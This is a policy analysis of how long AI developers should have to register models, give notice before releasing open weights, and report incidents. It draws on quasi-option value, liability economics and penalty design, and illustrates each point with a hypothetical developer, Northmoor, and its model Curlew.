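The economics of irreversible decisions gives a reason to ask developers to wait before publishing a model's weights. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that someone could build on now or leave wild for a while. Building on it would destroy the wilderness permanently, so anyone who expects to learn more about the wilderness's value should be more cautious about building now. Economists call the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value".

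Suppose publishing Curlew's weights brings a benefit of 10 if the model is sound. There is a 5% chance of a serious defect, which a notice period would reveal in time for Northmoor to cancel the release. Waiting subtracts 1 from the net benefit.

| Choice | If sound (95%) | If defective (5%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then release only if sound | 9 | −1 | 8.5 |
| Release now, and a defect does harm of 10 before withdrawal | 10 | −10 | 9.0 |
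| Release now, and a defect does harm of 300 | 10 | −300 | −5.5 |

The second row, where waiting isn't worthwhile, is like a hosted model that Northmoor can quickly switch off. The third row is like an open-weight model that stays in circulation. The two choices break even at a harm of 20, because 5% of 20 equals the loss from waiting.

Published figures called "option values" can measure different things. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, asked how the quasi-option value he developed with Arrow relates to the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's later work on business investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the exact relation. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait, whereas the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net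 gain from waiting. If a defect in Curlew would do harm of 60, the quasi-option value is 3 and the Dixit–Pindyck value, which subtracts the loss from waiting, is 2. A legislature choosing a notice period needs the Dixit–Pindyck value.

Waiting is worse than releasing immediately if nobody examines the notice. Northmoor would learn nothing and release the same model later. When a defect does harm of 300, the average result would be −6.5, which is 1 worse than releasing immediately. If examiners had an even chance of finding the defect, the average would be 1.0. The OECD lists the chance to learn as a necessary condition for quasi-option value, along with uncertainty and irreversibility.

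Somebody must also be able to act on what the examiners find. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies deciding when to adopt AI, cautions that delay creates a real option only if a meaningful decision follows. If Northmoor will publish Curlew whatever the tests show, and no court can stop it, the notice period can give hospitals time to prepare but can't prevent the release.

A further calculation suggests how long to wait. Assume that examiners have a 1 − exp(−d/10) chance of finding the defect within d days, and that each day of waiting counts as a loss of 0.05, or 1 over 20 days. If the possible harm is 300, the best notice period is 10 ln 30, or about 34 days. It falls to about 7 days for a harm of 20 and to zero for a harm of 10. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a single notice period for every open-weight model would be wasteful.

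Giving notice much earlier has a drawback, because what examiners learn by studying Curlew halfway through training can lose value as the model becomes more capable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the same problem in its analysis of when AI developers should pause to do safety research. What developers learn from an early pause protects more of their later work, but it can also become less useful as their models advance.

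Waiting may also delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models four release policies, from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions. Withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get a similar ability elsewhere, so it gives attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. If attackers took 20 days on average to find a substitute and defenders took 60, then under Commey's assumption about how substitutes spread, 78% of attackers but only 39% of defenders would have one after a 30-day wait. Giving defenders early access could correct this. Each of the four policies is best under some assumptions, so the results support case-by-case judgement more than any particular number of days.

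### Rules before harm and liability after it

A developer might object that it doesn't need a reporting deadline because victims can sue it after an accident. Economists have studied the broader question of whether governments should control dangerous activities with rules beforehand or liability afterwards.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations:

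- whether officials or private parties know more about the risk
- whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it
- whether victims would actually sue
- what each system costs to run

Northmoor knows more about Curlew than any official does, which favours liability. But a $5 billion accident would cost more than six years of Northmoor's revenue, and a victim might never discover that a copy of Curlew was involved. Both points favour rules made in advance. Shavell (1984) concluded in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone.

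*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives another reason to combine liability with regulation. It models negligence, under which a company pays for an accident only if a court decides it took too little care. The company must choose its precautions without knowing exactly what the court will require.

Suppose a safety test costs $3 million and cuts the expected losses from Northmoor's accidents from $10 million to $4 million, a net gain to society of $3 million. If Northmoor expects a court to hold it liable 40% of the time whether or not it tests, the test reduces its expected payments by only $2.4 million, so it won't run the test. If testing would also cut its chance of losing in court to 10%, its expected payments would fall from $4 million to $0.4 million, a saving of $3.6 million, and it would run the test.

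In this model, companies take too little care when the legal standard is very uncertain, and a minimum safety rule helps. When the standard is nearly certain, they may take too much care, and the rule makes things worse. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of high uncertainty because courts had little experience with it. The same is probably true of frontier AI today. Kolstad and colleagues also found that a minimum rule should require less care when companies also face liability than when the rule applies alone. In a comment with the same title, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) showed that the argument in the version published in 1990 needed one mild extra assumption.

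These economic models can't be used to calculate a deadline in days, because they deal with how much care a company takes and none of them includes a report that lets officials warn people. Kolstad and colleagues also acknowledged leaving out bankruptcy, administrative costs, precautions by victims and mistakes in the safety rule itself. The models do show that lawsuits are a weak substitute for early notice when the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. Courts can compensate smaller harms from a hosted model, so a legislature can allow more time to report them.

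### Deadlines for the four duties

The table gives one set of deadlines consistent with these calculations. The exact numbers are matters of judgement.

| Duty | Trigger | Ordinary deadline | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer registration | Starting to train or operate a covered model | Beforehand | 60 days after year-end for a company that newly passes a revenue test |
| Model registration | First outside access to the model | Short entry by that day, fuller entry 30 days later | About 30 days' notice before publishing the most capable open weights |
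| Material change | The changed model becomes available | Beforehand | 2 days afterwards for an urgent safety fix |
| Incident | Reasonable belief that it happened | First notice within 72 hours, full report within 30 days | First notice within 24 hours if the danger continues |

For developer registration, E is close to zero because Northmoor already knows its name, owners and telephone number. It should therefore file before it starts. But a company whose revenue makes it large may need time to add up its sales. Deadlines for reporting later changes should vary. Officials need a new emergency number within a day, but they can wait 30 days to learn that an investor has bought a few more shares.

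A developer registering a model knows the main facts on release day, so a longer deadline gains little. With a 90-day deadline, the developer could release a newer model before the filing is due. Grok 4's filing, for example, would have been due on 7 October 2025, only 25 days before xAI began sending users' requests to Grok 4.1. The industry's leading model can change even faster. If four companies each released a new leading model every four months, at evenly spaced times, the lead would change about once a month.

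The notice period for open weights has to fit the number of examiners. Suppose an authority has four, and each needs ten working days to study a model. They can finish eight notices in a month of 20 working days. If ten arrive each month, 24 will be waiting after a year. Those would take three months to clear, so a 34-day notice period would end before anyone started studying a newly submitted model. A longer period wouldn't solve this, because the queue would keep growing. The authority would have to hire more examiners or ask for advance notice of fewer models.

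The deadline for reporting a material change should depend on whether the developer can reverse it. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI releases as frequent patches that a company can reverse and rarer, larger changes that are harder to reverse. A two-level rule suits that pattern. Northmoor could list minor patches in a regular update and report a large rise in dangerous ability before customers get it. If Buhai's model is right, companies publish less just before a major change, so officials who relied on voluntary announcements would get the least information when they most needed it. An urgent fix that reduces risk should go live before the developer reports it, because delaying the fix would cause harm that the rule is meant to prevent.

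Legislators usually sort incidents into tiers by the severity of the harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for example, suggests a range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the most benign. But in the formula, the best deadline depends on how much harm another day without a report will do, which can differ from the harm already done. If Curlew contributed to a death, one more day may change little if Northmoor has shut down the only affected system, but it could be fatal if the same fault is still present in 300 hospitals. The EU's Code of Practice allows ten days in both cases unless another category applies. A better first question for the form would be whether the danger is continuing. A company that isn't sure should use the faster tier and let officials move the case to a slower one later.

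The Code lets companies add similar incidents to the report on the first one, as long as they keep to the first incident's deadline.

### Calendar days and extensions

Short deadlines should be counted in hours, including weekends, because attackers work at weekends too. If Northmoor discovers an intrusion at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 72-hour deadline ends at 5 p.m. on Monday, whereas a deadline of three business days ends on Wednesday. The shorter deadline helps only if both the company and the authority have someone on duty over the weekend.

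For longer filings, calendar days are easier to calculate across borders than working days, because Brussels and Sacramento have different public holidays. A deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday can move to the next working day. Staff would then have a normal working day to finish, and a run of holidays would not add a week to the deadline.

Extensions make sense for the full report but not for the first notice, which only has to include what the company already knows. A workable rule would require Northmoor to request an extension before the deadline, list the missing facts and give a new date. If officials don't reply, the extension could take effect automatically, but only once and for a fixed period. The Code's incident deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances". This wording is riskier because almost any serious accident could count as exceptional for the company involved.

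Google set tiered deadlines for other companies to fix software flaws, and later added a conditional extension. Under a policy it announced in 2014, it published the details of a flaw 90 days after telling the software's maker, whether or not a patch was ready. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, it could publish within seven days. After critics complained that some repairs are complicated, Google added a grace period, but only for flaws that the maker was about to patch, according to Virus Bulletin's *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism* (2015). The 90-day deadline is a poor precedent for registering an AI model, though, because it gave companies time to repair a flaw they already knew about.

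### Penalties that grow with delay

Few of the governments covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) attach a penalty to a reporting deadline. Of the paper's 105 records on serious incidents, 27 contain a duty or recommendation to report, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report.

A flat fine gives a late company no reason to hurry, since Northmoor would owe the same $1 million on day 200 as on day 4. A daily fine avoids this problem. In the first illustration, each day of delay costs Northmoor 2 and society 15, so a daily fine of 13 would make Northmoor bear the full cost of its delay. If it also bore the cost of errors, it would choose to report after 1.4 days.

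But a daily fine can discourage a company that has already stayed silent for a long time from coming forward. At $100,000 a day, Northmoor would owe $20 million after 200 days. If it thinks officials have a one-in-ten chance of discovering the incident, the expected cost of staying silent is only about $2 million, so it will come forward only if doing so cuts the fine by more than 90%. This discount should end once officials start asking questions. It also shouldn't apply to late 24-hour notices, or companies might plan to report late and pay the reduced fine.

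It is harder to tell whether a company hid an incident or never noticed it. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models a regulator that audits companies and fines them for unreported security breaches. The audits can't show whether a company knew about a breach it didn't report. The paper finds that it may be difficult to set a fine that leaves society better off, even under optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help other companies.

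If the regulator fines both kinds of company equally, it punishes honest mistakes but also gives companies a reason to invest in detection. If it excuses ignorance, companies have a reason not to look for incidents. A legislature can reduce this problem by creating one duty to monitor models and keep logs, and another to report what the company finds. Northmoor could then face a moderate fine for missing logs and a much larger one for hiding an incident that its staff had discussed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes records that reveal tampering, which could help a regulator establish when a company detected an incident and what it knew at each reporting stage.

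### One filing for several authorities

Authorities in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union could accept one first notice through a shared website, so that a company with 24 hours to warn people doesn't spend that time filling in separate forms. The company would choose which authorities receive the notice, and it would count as filed with all of them as soon as it was submitted. Each authority could then ask its own follow-up questions.

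The shared form should ask for facts and leave the legal classification until later. Northmoor can say within a day that someone copied Curlew's weights and that it knows of no injuries. Lawyers can decide afterwards whether this is a "critical safety incident" under New York law or a "serious incident" under EU law. The authorities would receive some notices that their own laws don't require, but they could close those files quickly.

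Keeping a shared notice confidential is harder. If one recipient's law lets journalists obtain the notice, Northmoor's lawyers will write it cautiously, and every authority will receive the same text. Governments would therefore need to agree on who may release a shared notice before they could expect developers to be candid in it.
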